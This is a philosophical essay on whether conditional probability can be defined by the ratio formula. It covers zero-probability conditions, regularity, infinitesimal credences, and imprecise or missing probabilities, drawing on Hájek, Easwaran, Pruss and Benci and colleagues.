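Makinson finds the same contrast in probability. Expansion corresponds to the ratio formula with Adams's convention, under which everything has probability 1 given a condition of probability zero. A revisionary conditional probability instead gives an ordinary probability function for such a condition, and some propositions that were certain are no longer certain.

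For the person who knows that the die landed on an odd number, one natural revision is to return to the credences they had before they found out, which makes P(two given even) 1/3. But suppose they know the number is odd because they saw a five, and a six is easier to mistake for a five than a two is. They might then think a six much more probable than a two, given that the number is even. Their present unconditional probabilities don't determine which revision to use, since every even face has probability 0.

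It also matters whether the person accepts the condition or only supposes it. Makinson draws this distinction when discussing Jonny Blamey's suggestion about conditions of very low probability, say below 0.01. If such a condition turns out to be true, we may begin to doubt the probabilities that made it so unlikely, but merely exploring its consequences gives us no reason to. The same seems true of rejected propositions. A witness who remembers a coin landing heads should start to doubt that memory after seeing a convincing film of it landing tails, but not after merely supposing that it landed tails.

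One version of conditional probability even allows P(B given B) to be less than 1. In what Makinson calls screened revision, some beliefs are protected, and a sentence that conflicts with them leaves all beliefs unchanged. The probabilistic counterpart sets P(A given B) equal to P(A) when B is too unbelievable to take seriously, so if such a B has probability 0, P(B given B) is also 0. Hájek could fairly answer that a person who ignores B has not supposed it.

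Easwaran accepts that people revise their beliefs, but regards this as a separate process. They first give up a belief, then use conditional probabilities from the revised state. In that state "even" has a positive probability again, so the ratio is defined. Alternatively, one conditional probability function can contain the whole policy for revising. Makinson shows that if every consistent condition yields an ordinary probability function, the propositions with probability 1 given A form a revised belief set that obeys the standard rules of revision. The difference between these descriptions seems to be largely one of presentation. Both require the person to have a policy for revision in addition to their present unconditional probabilities.

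### Leaving the probabilities undefined

A defender of the ratio definition can say that P(A given B) is undefined whenever P(B) is zero. This seems acceptable for conditions already ruled out, because an earlier probability function can usually supply a value. At 11:59 the chance of tails was 1/2, so the ratio for that time gives a chance of 1 for tails given tails. In a deterministic world no earlier chance would help, but it is unclear what anyone would use such a conditional chance for.

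The reply is harder to accept for conditions that could be true. If P(A) is 1 and P(B) is above zero, then P(A and B) equals P(B), and the ratio is 1. So on the ratio account, a proposition with probability 1 has either probability 1 or no probability under any condition. Pfeifer finds this counterintuitive. For example, "The dart misses 1/4" has probability 1, but given that the dart lands on 1/4 or 3/4, it is no longer certain that it misses 1/4. Pfeifer also reports experiments in which people judged that a proposition's certainty implies nothing about its probability under a further condition.

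Hájek's appeal to Kolmogorov's general definition, which gives 1/2 for the dart pair, is weaker than it looks. As Myrvold notes, Kolmogorov called the idea of a probability given an isolated hypothesis of probability zero "inadmissible".

However, science seems to need such conditions. In an example of Easwaran's, a researcher wants to know how the energy of a particle ejected from an atomic nucleus depends on its direction. Each exact direction may have probability zero, but the particle has to go in one of them. Myrvold's answer for evidence of this kind is that no real observer can discriminate between infinitely many outcomes. The researcher learns only that the direction lies within some range, and a range can have positive probability.

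Exact hypotheses are harder to avoid than exact evidence. Hájek cites an example by the philosopher Isaac Levi, in which the chance that a coin lands heads could be any number from 0 to 1, and each number has probability zero. Given that the chance is exactly 0.7, the probability of heads should be 0.7. This is arguably a better example than any of the seven, since the value is informative and doesn't depend on a choice of scale, because the condition itself states the chance.

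Myrvold would treat the numbers in such a case as an auxiliary function, useful for calculating other probabilities. Suppose the coin's chance of heads, p, is evenly distributed between 0 and 1. The probability of heads is the integral of p from 0 to 1, which is 1/2. The probability that the coin lands heads and p is below 1/2 is the integral of p from 0 to 1/2, which is 1/8. So the probability that p is below 1/2, given heads, is (1/8) / (1/2) = 1/4, an ordinary ratio with a positive denominator. None of these results would change if we changed the function's value at p = 0.7 from 0.7 to 0.

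That defends the statistician's calculations well, but saying that the probability of heads given a chance of exactly 0.7 has no value is still odd. Given that the chance is between 0.69 and 0.71, the probability of heads lies between the same limits, and narrower ranges bring it as close to 0.7 as we like. The coin and the dart are similar, because the probability of heads is 1/2 given any range of positions around 1/4, however narrow. The dart pair is different, because narrow ranges of equal width in position lead to 1/2, while narrow ranges of equal width in the square root lead to 0.37. "Undefined" is therefore a much more plausible answer for the dart pair than for Levi's coin.

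Hájek objects that a limit of ratios is a more complicated analysis than the ratio formula. He is right, so Levi's coin does count against the formula. But a limit of ratios still starts from unconditional probabilities, so an example we can analyze this way gives little support to the further claim that conditional probability must be primitive.

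## Regularity and infinitesimals as a rescue

The ratio P(A and B) / P(B) is 0/0 only if B has probability zero. If only impossible propositions have probability zero, as regularity requires, then the ratio is defined for every condition that could be true. Someone who accepts regularity can agree with Hájek that the dart has a probability of 1/2 of landing on 1/4, given that it lands on 1/4 or 3/4, and still treat this probability as a ratio. They disagree with him only about the probability of the condition, which they take to be very small but positive.

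Hájek lists the mathematician John Kemeny and the philosophers Abner Shimony, Rudolf Carnap and Robert Stalnaker among the supporters of regularity. Lewis held it too, while de Finetti and Levi opposed it.

### Which possibilities need a positive probability

Regularity is a different requirement for each meaning of "possible". Hájek's *Staying Regular?* begins with logical possibility. "Clinton is the number 17" doesn't contradict any law of logic, but a rational person can surely give it credence 0.

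Lewis's version of regularity applies to every proposition that is true at some possible world, meaning a complete way things could have been. He applied it to the credences a rational agent would have before receiving any evidence. Hájek objects that there could have been no thinking beings at all, and that a thinker may reasonably assign credence 0 to this possibility.

He finds it more plausible to require a positive credence for every live possibility, one that the person has not ruled out. Someone who has just seen a coin land heads has ruled out tails, but someone about to watch the dart land has not ruled out any landing point.

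### Arguments from open-mindedness and betting

Lewis's best-known argument is that it is unreasonably stubborn to give probability zero to something that could be true. Someone who conditionalizes, replacing P(A) with P(A given E) on learning E, can never come to believe a proposition that starts at zero. If P(A) is 0, then P(A and E) is also 0, so the ratio P(A and E)/P(E) is 0 for any evidence E with positive probability.

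Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, answers that credences resist evidence in much the same way under regularity. Suppose that a person's credence in "the dart lands on 1/4" is infinitesimal. Evidence with probability 1/1000 can multiply it by at most 1000, and a thousand times an infinitesimal is still infinitesimal. The person will therefore believe the proposition only on evidence that had infinitesimal probability. Opponents of regularity can likewise say that a person will come to believe a proposition of probability zero only on evidence of probability zero, provided that probabilities conditional on such evidence are defined.

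Lewis also argued that every proposition that could be true must have positive probability, because it should make sense to conditionalize on it. This follows only if conditional probability is the ratio, which Hájek denies, so the argument doesn't work against him.

Kemeny, Shimony and Stalnaker called regularity "strict coherence". Ordinary coherence forbids a set of bets that is certain to lose money, and strict coherence also forbids bets that might lose and cannot win. Someone whose credence in "the dart lands on 1/4" is 0 would regard £0 as a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if it does. If they sell the bet at that price, they may lose £1 and cannot gain anything.

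Easwaran replies that a credence commits a person only to bets at prices better than the fair one. At exactly the fair price, other considerations can decide whether to bet, and here the possibility of losing is a good reason to refuse. The ordinary betting argument for the probability axioms still works, because if a set of bets is certain to lose £1, we can improve each price by a fraction of a penny and the set will still lose.

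A similar problem arises in decision theory. Hájek compares getting nothing with a gamble that pays a million dollars if the dart lands on 1/2 and nothing otherwise. If the probability of landing on 1/2 is zero, both options have an expected value of zero, although the gamble could turn out much better and can't turn out worse. If the probability is an infinitesimal d, the gamble's expected value is a million times d, which is more than zero. Easwaran's tie-breaking rule also favours the gamble.

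Many people probably accept regularity for a simpler reason. They expect a probability function to distinguish what might happen from what can't. Wenmackers (2024) points out in *Remote Possibilities in Branching Time Structures* that models with infinitely long futures typically give each one prior probability zero, even though it could become actual. Easwaran thinks the numbers alone don't have to draw this distinction. A probability model also contains a set of live possibilities, which includes the point 1/4 whatever probability we give it. Conditional probabilities can also draw the distinction. Given that either the dart lands on 1/4 or a contradiction is true, the first has probability 1 and the second 0.

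### The clash with conditionalization

Regularity can rescue the ratio formula only if rationality requires it. If even one rational person gives probability zero to a dart hitting either of two points, but has a credence of 1/2 that it hits the first given that it hits one of the two, the formula fails to analyze that credence. Hájek therefore argues that the formula's defenders must hold either that every rational credence function is regular or that no rational person ever has a credence conditional on something with probability zero.

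Hájek thinks conditionalization makes the first option untenable. Someone who conditionalizes on learning that a die landed odd then has credence 0 in "even", although the die could have landed even. If regularity applies at all times, updating by conditionalization is always irrational. Hájek jokes that regularity also gives a new proof that God does not exist, since an omniscient being would be certain which world is actual and would therefore be irrational.

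Lewis can reply that he required regularity only of initial credences. This removes the contradiction but doesn't help the ratio formula, because the person who has learned "odd" still has credence 0 in "even".

The version about live possibilities does better. Easwaran notes that conditionalization is compatible with regularity if learning something removes the alternatives from the set of live possibilities. "Even" is then not live when its credence reaches 0. The ratio formula still gives no value for P(even given even), but the defender can reply that nobody needs probabilities conditional on what they have ruled out. This combination seems to be the best answer to the dilemma. It gives every live condition a positive probability and leaves conditional credences undefined for the rest.

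A different reply is to replace conditionalization with Jeffrey's rule. Easwaran reports that many philosophers accept this rule because they doubt that anyone ever gains evidence with certainty. A person who becomes 80% confident that the die shows an even number keeps 20% credence in "odd", so every ratio remains defined. But the person can then never become certain of anything contingent, even after a long look at the die in good light.

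Hájek sets out a parallel dilemma for chance: either chances are always regular, or conditional chances never exist when the condition has chance zero. If the past is no longer chancy, as Lewis held, regularity could apply at most to what is still open given the laws of nature and history so far. This restriction is reasonable, but the exact moment at which a radium atom will decay is still open, and each moment has a real-valued chance of zero. Keeping chances regular therefore requires infinitesimal chances, which some theories of chance exclude. A relative frequency is a ratio of whole numbers, and a limit of such frequencies is a real number, so neither can be infinitesimal. Anyone who identifies chances with frequencies, or with propensities defined by limiting frequencies, therefore cannot use this rescue.

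### Dividing one infinitesimal by another

When we can list the possibilities, we can satisfy regularity with ordinary real numbers by giving them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. But a regular function that covers every landing point of the dart must give infinitesimal probabilities to uncountably many of them, by the counting argument behind the Four Horn theorem.

Easwaran gives a more realistic example, in which measurements narrow a physical constant down to a range and every exact value in that range remains possible. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, argues that we can handle the cases that arise in science without infinitesimals, by choosing an ordinary probability function that preserves "enough" regularity. For instance, a physicist could give a positive real probability to each value that some theory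 singles out, and spread the remaining probability over the whole range. The ratio formula would then work for those exact hypotheses, but this approach wouldn't work for the dart, because equal positive real probabilities for all the points would add up to more than 1.

In the 1960s, the logician Abraham Robinson proved that some number systems contain infinitesimals as well as all the real numbers, and obey the usual rules of arithmetic. Their members are called hyperreal numbers. If d is a positive infinitesimal, so are 2d, d/5 and d², while 1/d is larger than every real number. Lewis and Skyrms both proposed in 1980 that credences could take hyperreal values. They relied on a construction by Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg that gives a positive probability to every point where the dart could land.

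If the dart has probability d of landing on 1/4 and the same probability of landing on 3/4, it has probability 2d of landing on one or the other. So

P(1/4 given 1/4 or 3/4) = d / (2d) = 1/2.

This approach also supports the other judgments about the dart. The probability that the dart hits 1/4, given that it hits 1/4, is d/d = 1. If a fair coin is tossed independently of the dart, the probability that the coin lands heads and the dart hits 1/4 is d/2, so the probability of heads given that the dart hits 1/4 is (d/2)/d = 1/2.

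The calculation for the pair assumes that both points have the same infinitesimal probability. Someone who thinks in terms of the square root of the dart's position, as in Myrvold's example, might instead give 3/4 a probability of 1.73d, which would make the ratio about 0.37. This would change the probability of any stretch of the interval by at most an infinitesimal. So infinitesimals let us express the judgment that the points are equally likely, but they don't show that it is correct.

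### Nobody can say which infinitesimal

Hájek's main objection is that infinitesimal probabilities are "ineffable". We can call one "d", but we can't say which number it is. The reason lies in how mathematicians construct hyperreal numbers.

One method represents each hyperreal number by an endless sequence of real numbers. The constant sequence 1/100, 1/100, 1/100, ... represents the real number 1/100. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... represents an infinitesimal, d. We add, multiply and divide position by position, so 2d is 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on. One number is smaller than another if its sequence is smaller at "most" positions. Since d is smaller than 1/100 at every position after the hundredth, d is less than 1/100, and the same reasoning shows that d is less than every other positive real number.

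The construction needs a precise meaning for "most". A finite set of positions must not count as most. If two sets count, their overlap must count too. If a set counts, so must any larger set that contains it. For every set of positions, either that set or the set of all the other positions must count. A collection of sets that meets these conditions is a free ultrafilter.

The conditions leave infinitely many choices open. For example, the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ... represents the number 1 if the odd-numbered positions count as most, and 0 if the even-numbered ones do. The axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, implies that some free ultrafilter exists but gives us no way to describe one. Hájek complains that when he asks for a specific infinitesimal probability, "the best they can do is gesture".

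The choice of ultrafilter doesn't matter for the dart pair, because dividing d by 2d gives 1/2 at every position. Easwaran also mentions that Vladimir Kanovei and Saharon Shelah showed in 2004 that one can define a particular hyperreal number system using the axiom of choice. But their definition doesn't determine which infinitesimal in the system is the probability that the dart lands on 1/4.

The objection is stronger when the choice of ultrafilter affects the answer. Kremer's *Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries* (2014) discusses a theory of a lottery with one ticket for each whole number. In a simple version, we find the fraction of odd tickets among the first n tickets, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and treat the resulting sequence as a hyperreal number. The sequence is 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, ... The probability of an odd ticket is exactly 1/2 if the ultrafilter contains the set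 of even-numbered positions, and 1/2 plus an infinitesimal if it doesn't.

For other events the difference is far from infinitesimal. For example, tickets whose number has an odd number of digits make up about 91% of the first 999 tickets, about 9% of the first 9,999, about 91% of the first 99,999, and so on. The probability of drawing one can therefore be about 0.91 or about 0.09, depending on the ultrafilter. Perhaps the idea of a fair lottery doesn't determine this probability. In that case, it seems wrong to represent someone's opinion about the lottery by a single function that gives the event a definite value.

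If Pruss is right, behaviour wouldn't reveal the right infinitesimals either. According to *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025), he claims that any infinitesimal-valued probability function can be turned into a different one that gives the same verdicts about expected utility. This problem is less serious than it sounds, because in Jeffrey's decision theory a person's preferences don't always determine their real-valued credences.

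### Adding up infinitely many probabilities

Hájek also objects that infinitesimals are incompatible with countable additivity. Suppose each ticket in the whole-number lottery has infinitesimal probability d. The first n tickets then have total probability nd, which is infinitesimal for every whole number n, so the totals don't approach 1. They don't approach any other number either. If a number s is at least as large as every total, so is the smaller number s − d, because adding one more ticket to any total doesn't take it past s. The usual definition of an infinite sum as a limit therefore gives no answer.

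Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, define infinite sums differently. They call their theory non-Archimedean probability, after the mathematical term for number systems with infinitesimals. For the fair lottery, they calculate the fraction of tickets in each finite set that belong to the event. They then use an ultrafilter to combine these fractions into one hyperreal number.

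Their ultrafilter must also be chosen so that, for any given ticket, the finite sets containing it count as most of the finite sets. Ticket 7, for example, then makes up a positive fraction of most finite sets, so its probability is positive. If the same procedure gives the infinite number α as the total number of tickets, each ticket has probability 1/α, and all of them together have probability α × 1/α = 1. To describe an unfair lottery, one gives the tickets different weights.

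Under this definition, the probability of a union of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities, even if there are uncountably many events. Every set of outcomes has a probability, including sets that are not measurable in Kolmogorov's theory. Finite problems keep their usual answers. For example, in *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011), an earlier paper on the theory, any particular result of n tosses of a fair coin has probability 1/2ⁿ.

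This largely answers the objection for anyone willing to give up Kolmogorov's axiom. Hájek admits that he has little respect for the textbooks on conditional probability himself, but he argues that nobody can rescue the ratio formula with infinitesimals and also claim to be defending the standard theory. The conflict also arises without infinitesimals. *Fair infinite lotteries, qualitative probability, and regularity* considers only comparisons of the form "this is at least as probable as that", and argues that for an evenly spread continuous quantity, even a weak form of regularity violates the comparative counterpart of countable additivity.

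### Endless heads

Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals fail to rescue regularity even for a series of coin tosses. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin once a second forever, and let x be the probability that every toss lands heads. Since the tosses are independent, x is half the probability that every toss after the first lands heads. But those later tosses are also an endless series of fair tosses, differing from the whole series only in starting a second later. So the probability that they all land heads should also be x. This gives x = x/2, which is true only if x is 0.

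Ruth Weintraub replied that the difference between the two series matters, because one is part of the other. If the whole series lands heads, so do the later tosses, but the reverse doesn't hold. Benci and colleagues agree. In a model of the whole series, the later tosses all land heads with probability 2x, but in a model that starts with the second toss, that probability is x. They think Williamson mixes the values from these two models.

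Williamson also described a second coin, which makes this reply less convincing. Its first toss happens at the same moment as the original coin's second toss. The second coin's probability of landing heads forever should equal the original coin's, which is x, since both coins produce an endless series of fair tosses. But it should also equal the probability that the original coin lands heads on every toss from the second onward, which is 2x, since those two series match toss for toss. It can't equal both if x is positive. We can describe both coins in one model, so the argument doesn't require switching models. Benci and colleagues reply that the second coin's probability needn't be 2x. That is consistent, but it means that two similar coins tossed at the same moments can have different probabilities of landing heads every time.

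Benci and colleagues also discuss an argument by Matthew Parker about a point chosen at random on a circle of radius 1. Suppose we mark a starting point and then keep marking points clockwise around the circle, each a distance of 1 along the circumference from the last. The circumference is 2π, which is irrational, so no mark falls on an earlier one. If we rotate the circle clockwise by a distance of 1, each mark moves to the position of the next. The rotated set is therefore the original set without its starting point. If rotation doesn't affect probability, the two sets are equally probable, so the starting point has probability 0.

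They give the same diagnosis here as for the coins. But both sets lie on the same circle, so a single model contains them both, and any regular function has to give them different probabilities. The choice seems to be between regularity and symmetry, and Benci and colleagues choose regularity. They think a set of outcomes should always be more probable than any of its proper subsets, even if the members of the two sets match one to one.

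That choice is easier to accept for credences than for chances, since it is hard to see why a physical process should distinguish between a set and its rotated copy. The choice doesn't undermine the calculation for the dart pair, because every point can still have the same infinitesimal probability, and the symmetry fails only for certain infinite sets. Taking conditional probability as primitive doesn't avoid every problem of this kind. Dorr's coin, tossed throughout an infinite past and future, produced a similar conflict between symmetry and independence without infinitesimals.

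Easwaran argues that x cannot be infinitesimal. Hyperreal number systems contain infinite whole numbers, and for such a number N, the usual formula gives a run of N heads the probability 1/2ᴺ. That run would include all the ordinary tosses and more, so x, the probability of endless heads, should be at least as large. But for any infinitesimal, there is an infinite N for which 1/2ᴺ is larger. So x would have to be larger than every infinitesimal and smaller than every positive real number, which is impossible. Benci and colleagues reply that the value 1/2ᴺ comes from a different theory, which does not assign a probability to endless heads. Their own theory covers both events and gives the run of N heads a probability smaller than 1/2ᴺ.

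### More possibilities than numbers

One can also try to defeat regularity by adding possibilities. In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek imagines a dart thrown at all the hyperreal numbers between 0 and 1. Each point lies inside an interval of every infinitesimal width. If an interval's probability equals its width, the probability of hitting the point must be smaller than every infinitesimal in the system, so it is 0. The defender can add still smaller infinitesimals, but Hájek can then throw a dart at the larger system, an exchange he compares to an arms race.

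Pruss (2012), in *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity*, proved that if the number system stays fixed, an opponent of regularity can always find a set of outcomes for which regularity fails. Arrange the outcomes in an order, and for each outcome x, let S(x) be the set of outcomes before it. If x comes before y, then S(y) contains everything in S(x), plus x. By regularity x has positive probability, so S(y) is more probable than S(x). The sets S(x) therefore all have different probabilities, so there must be at least as many numbers in the system as outcomes. But for any number system, some set of outcomes has more members than the system has numbers, so regularity fails for that set.

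The theorem assumes nothing about symmetry. It also affects Lewis's own position. Bernstein and Wattenberg's construction covers the points of an interval, but Lewis thought there are at least as many possible worlds as sets of real numbers, which is a larger infinity.

The defender can choose a different number system for each problem. Hofweber (2014) argues in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures* that the cardinality arguments rest on a misunderstanding of the role of numbers in measuring probability. Any set of events, however large, has a regular probability function with hyperreal values. Benci and colleagues construct their number system from the set of outcomes, so Pruss's theorem doesn't apply to their theory.

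Hájek objects that Kolmogorov's approach settles the range of probabilities first, and he asks how we could state an additivity axiom without knowing what the numbers are. This objection seems weak, because the rule P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) for exclusive events makes sense in any number system with addition. Benci and colleagues point out that a fair die needs only fractions, though we don't usually say so. Hájek's suggestion that there might be too many live possibilities to form a set is a more serious worry, because neither construction would then cover all of them at once.

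### Infinitesimal credences in a physical world

Easwaran's main argument is about whether a physical being could have an infinitesimal credence. He assumes that the physical facts determine a person's credences and that real numbers can describe all physical quantities. So some function must take a description of the world in real numbers and give the person's credence in each proposition. Finally, he assumes that this function is simple enough that standard set theory can prove it exists without the axiom of choice.

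Robert Solovay and Hugh Woodin showed that, given certain assumptions about very large infinite sets, this weaker set theory is consistent with every set of real numbers having a measure (a generalisation of length). But given any hyperreal number that isn't real, one can define a set of real numbers that has no measure. So the weaker theory can't prove that there is a function that turns real numbers into infinitesimals. Easwaran concludes that nobody's credence in an ordinary proposition, such as "the dart lands on 1/4", is infinitesimal.

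Easwaran's assumption about complexity generalises the idea that a computer could simulate any mental process. He notes that it is much weaker than that idea, since it allows many functions that no computer can calculate. An advocate of infinitesimals might object that they are describing an idealised rational agent, not anything in a person's head, and that philosophers idealise such agents in many ways. Easwaran replies that other idealisations, such as perfect logical ability, remove a limitation that real people have, whereas this one adds a structure that nothing physical has.

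He does accept infinitesimals as a convenient way to describe other facts about credences, but this does little to help the ratio formula. An analysis of conditional credence should explain what it consists in, and d/(2d) doesn't do that if it is only a convenient way to calculate a conditional credence of 1/2.

### What regularity would leave unsolved

If none of these objections succeeds and every live possibility has a positive probability, the ratio formula would handle the dart, the equator and Levi's coin. It would still have trouble with imprecise and missing probabilities.

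An imprecise credence in rain that ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 is well above zero, so it already satisfies regularity. The probability functions that represent the person's opinion can all be regular and still disagree about the probability of rain, so the ratio formula has no single number for its denominator.

Regularity, as defined so far, restricts only which propositions can have probability zero, so it allows probability gaps, where a proposition has no probability at all. In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek uses a stronger version that requires a positive probability for every live possibility, which excludes gaps as well as zeros. But the arguments from open-mindedness and betting don't support this stronger version, because someone who has no credence in a proposition hasn't stubbornly rejected it or set a price for any bet on it. The theory of Benci and colleagues can assign a number to every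 proposition, but that doesn't show that a rational person must have a matching credence.

Rejecting the axiom of choice, which mathematicians use to prove that some sets have no measure, wouldn't remove all the gaps either. In *Regular probability comparisons imply the Banach–Tarski paradox*, Pruss (2014) shows that the existence of anything like regular probabilities implies a weak form of the axiom, which is strong enough to prove that sets without a measure exist.

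So regularity would at most solve the problem of zero denominators. Even there, it supports the formula better than it supports the claim that unconditional probability comes first. In *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, Brickhill and Horsten (2018) prove that every function in the theory of Benci and colleagues is infinitesimally close to a Popper function, which takes conditional probability as basic, and that every Popper function is infinitesimally close to a function in that theory. We can therefore often describe the same judgments with either kind of function, and the question is which description explains the other.

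For the dart pair, the defender can say that both points have probability d because we judge them equally likely before supposing anything. Levi's coin is harder to explain this way. If "the chance of heads is exactly 0.7" has probability d, then "the chance is exactly 0.7 and the coin lands heads" should have probability 0.7d. But the obvious reason for choosing 0.7d is that the probability of heads given that the chance is 0.7 is itself 0.7, and this is the conditional probability that the ratio was supposed to explain.

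## Conditions with imprecise or missing probabilities

Kolmogorov's general definition, an integral equation, still uses the unconditional probability of "A and B". Hájek argues that both it and the ratio formula therefore fail when this probability is imprecise or missing.

### An imprecise election

Few people could state to ten decimal places the probability that a particular party will win the next election, and many would hesitate between 0.4 and 0.6. Hájek thinks this hesitation can be rational. For instance, the highest price at which someone would buy a bet may be lower than the lowest price at which they would sell it, without exposing them to a certain loss.

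As in the Four Horn theorem, we can represent an imprecise opinion by a set of probability functions, one for each acceptable way of making it precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion.

Let D be the proposition that the party wins, and suppose somebody will toss an unrelated fair coin. The probability of heads given D is exactly 1/2. But if P(D) ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, then P(heads and D) ranges from 0.2 to 0.3. Dividing the second range by the first gives a range from 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 to 0.3/0.4 = 3/4, not 1/2.

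The defender of the ratio can reply that we should divide separately for each function in the set. For the two functions at the extremes, this gives

P1(heads and D) / P1(D) = 0.2 / 0.4 = 1/2

P2(heads and D) / P2(D) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 1/2.

The functions in between also give 1/2, so the conditional probability is precise even though both terms of the ratio are imprecise. Easwaran thinks this reply may well save the ratio analysis. One can also apply Kolmogorov's integral equation to each function separately, so if the reply works, the election example doesn't refute his general definition either.

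Hájek answers that a defender who says this has "only done my work for me". The ratio formula isn't stated in terms of sets of functions, so an analysis that needs them is a different analysis. This is true, but it gives little support to his claim that conditional probability is primitive, because the new analysis still starts from unconditional probabilities. We also have to apply the addition rule to each function separately, since P(D) and P(not-D) both range from 0.4 to 0.6 and add up to exactly 1 only within a single function.

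The view that conditional probability is primitive also requires sets of probability functions. On that view, the person's credence in D is P(D given T), where T is a necessary truth. This credence is just as imprecise as before, so no single two-place function can represent it.

Wheeler and Cozman, in *On the Imprecision of Full Conditional Probabilities*, show that starting from conditional probability can produce imprecision where none was expected. In their example, somebody tosses a coin that can land on its edge, with probability zero. Half the edge is amber and half is blue. The person then tosses a second coin, which depends on how the first one landed. After heads, the second coin's edge is one-third amber and two-thirds blue. After tails, it is two-thirds amber and one-third blue. If the first coin landed on its edge, the second coin is like the first. Wheeler and Cozman specify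 the probabilities for the first toss, and for the second toss given each result of the first, including the probability of each colour if a coin lands on its edge.

Now suppose that exactly one of the two coins lands on its edge. The probability that the first lands heads and the second lands on blue is then 0 if the first coin lands on its edge, and 2/3 if the first lands heads and the second lands on its edge. The example doesn't determine how probable these cases are given that exactly one coin lands on its edge, so the answer could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Wheeler and Cozman conclude that the reasons for taking conditional probability as primitive are also reasons for using sets of two-place functions.

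### The charge of circularity

Hájek has another answer that would help his case more. The set is supposed to contain every probability function that fits the person's state of opinion, which includes conditional opinions such as a credence of 1/2 in heads given D. If we need these opinions to pick out the set, we can't use the set to explain what they are.

A third function, with P(D) = 0.4 and P(heads and D) = 0.3, shows why we might need them. Both numbers lie within the person's ranges, but their ratio is 3/4. We must exclude this function from the set, and the obvious reason is that the person's credence in heads given D is 1/2.

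However, the defender can exclude the third function without mentioning conditional probability. The person also thinks that "D and heads" is exactly as probable as "D and tails", whereas the third function gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. Any function that makes them equally probable and gives D a positive probability has a ratio of 1/2. Someone can compare these unconditional probabilities without having a precise value for either.

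Sets of functions must capture comparisons like this anyway, because the range of each proposition's probability doesn't determine the set. Dorr, in *Does non-measurability favour imprecision?*, gives an example by the statistician Peter Walley, which uses three propositions A, B and C, exactly one of which is true:

| Function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Second | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
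| Third | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

One set contains the first two functions and all their weighted averages. A larger set contains all three functions and their weighted averages. Every proposition, including compounds such as "A or B", has the same range in both sets. But the probability of A always exceeds that of B by exactly 1/3 in the smaller set, and not always in the larger one. Dorr takes such examples as a reason to doubt that we know what it is for someone's opinion to correspond to one set rather than another. The examples also show that an unconditional opinion can distinguish two sets.

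Hájek's example of a conditional judgment that we can't reduce to unconditional ones is that every possible proposition has probability 1 given itself. In the election case this judgment rules out no probability function, since P(D and D) / P(D) is 1 whenever P(D) is positive.

The charge is harder to answer without a symmetry to appeal to. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 that turnout will be high, given that the party wins. The defender can say that this person judges "turnout is high and the party wins" to be 0.7 times as probable as "the party wins", which is formally a comparison of unconditional probabilities. But most people would arrive at 0.7 by supposing that the party wins and asking how likely a high turnout would then be. So the set-of-functions reply gives the right values without obvious circularity, but it seems to reverse the order of explanation in at least some cases.

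### Joe's coin

Hájek puts more weight on conditions that have no probability at all. The probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that Joe tosses it fairly, is 1/2. But we don't know who Joe is or whether he has any interest in tossing coins, so it seems reasonable to have no credence at all in "Joe tosses the coin fairly". In that case both terms of the ratio are undefined. Hájek compares assigning the conditional probability anyway to recognising that "Joe is a liar, therefore Joe is a liar" is a valid argument, even though there is no fact about whether its premise is true.

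The credence of 1/2 can also guide behaviour. A bet might pay £1 if Joe's toss lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, with the stake returned if he doesn't toss the coin. Someone can regard 50p as a fair price for this bet without any view about how likely Joe is to toss the coin. Hájek argues similarly from free choices and quantum measurements, which may also lack objective chances.

The defender could appeal to the principle of indifference to argue that the missing probabilities exist, but the principle leads to contradictory values. It says that we should give equal probabilities to alternatives when we have no reason to favour one of them. Joe either tosses the coin or doesn't, so P(toss) is 1/2 and P(heads and toss) is 1/4, which gives the right ratio. But Joe also either tosses the coin while whistling "Waltzing Matilda" or doesn't, so tossing it while whistling that tune should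 have probability 1/2 as well. The same goes for tossing it while singing "The Star-Spangled Banner". He can't whistle one tune while singing the other, so the probability that he tosses the coin would have to be at least 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which contradicts the original value of 1/2.

Hájek allows that someone might estimate P(toss) from how often people toss coins, but sees no reason why they must. It also wouldn't matter much what estimate they chose. If P(toss) is 0.001, then P(heads and toss) is 0.0005, and the ratio is still 1/2. We get 0.0005 by halving 0.001, and we halve it because the coin would have a probability of 1/2 of landing heads if Joe tossed it.

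Another reply is that we can know a ratio without knowing its terms. If two children balance on a seesaw at equal distances from the middle, we know that the ratio of their weights is 1 even if we don't know what they weigh. Hájek answers that the children do have weights, and it would make no sense to say that the ratio is 1 but neither child has any particular weight. But someone with no credence in "Joe tosses the coin" doesn't have an undiscovered one.

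This seems right as an objection to dividing numbers that don't exist. A better version of the reply would use the seesaw only to compare. We can see that two children balance without a unit of weight, and perhaps someone can likewise judge "Joe tosses heads" and "Joe tosses tails" equally probable without giving either a number. But both propositions entail that Joe tosses the coin, so it is no longer clear that someone who compares them has no attitude towards that possibility.

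The defender can again use sets of functions. If the person has no view about Joe, their set might include a function for every value of P(toss) above 0, each with a ratio of 1/2. It can't include a function that gives P(toss) = 0, for which the ratio is undefined. Hájek objects that this reply confuses having no probability with having a very imprecise one. Each function in the set represents a way of making the person's opinion precise, and someone who refuses to give a probability has no opinion to make precise.

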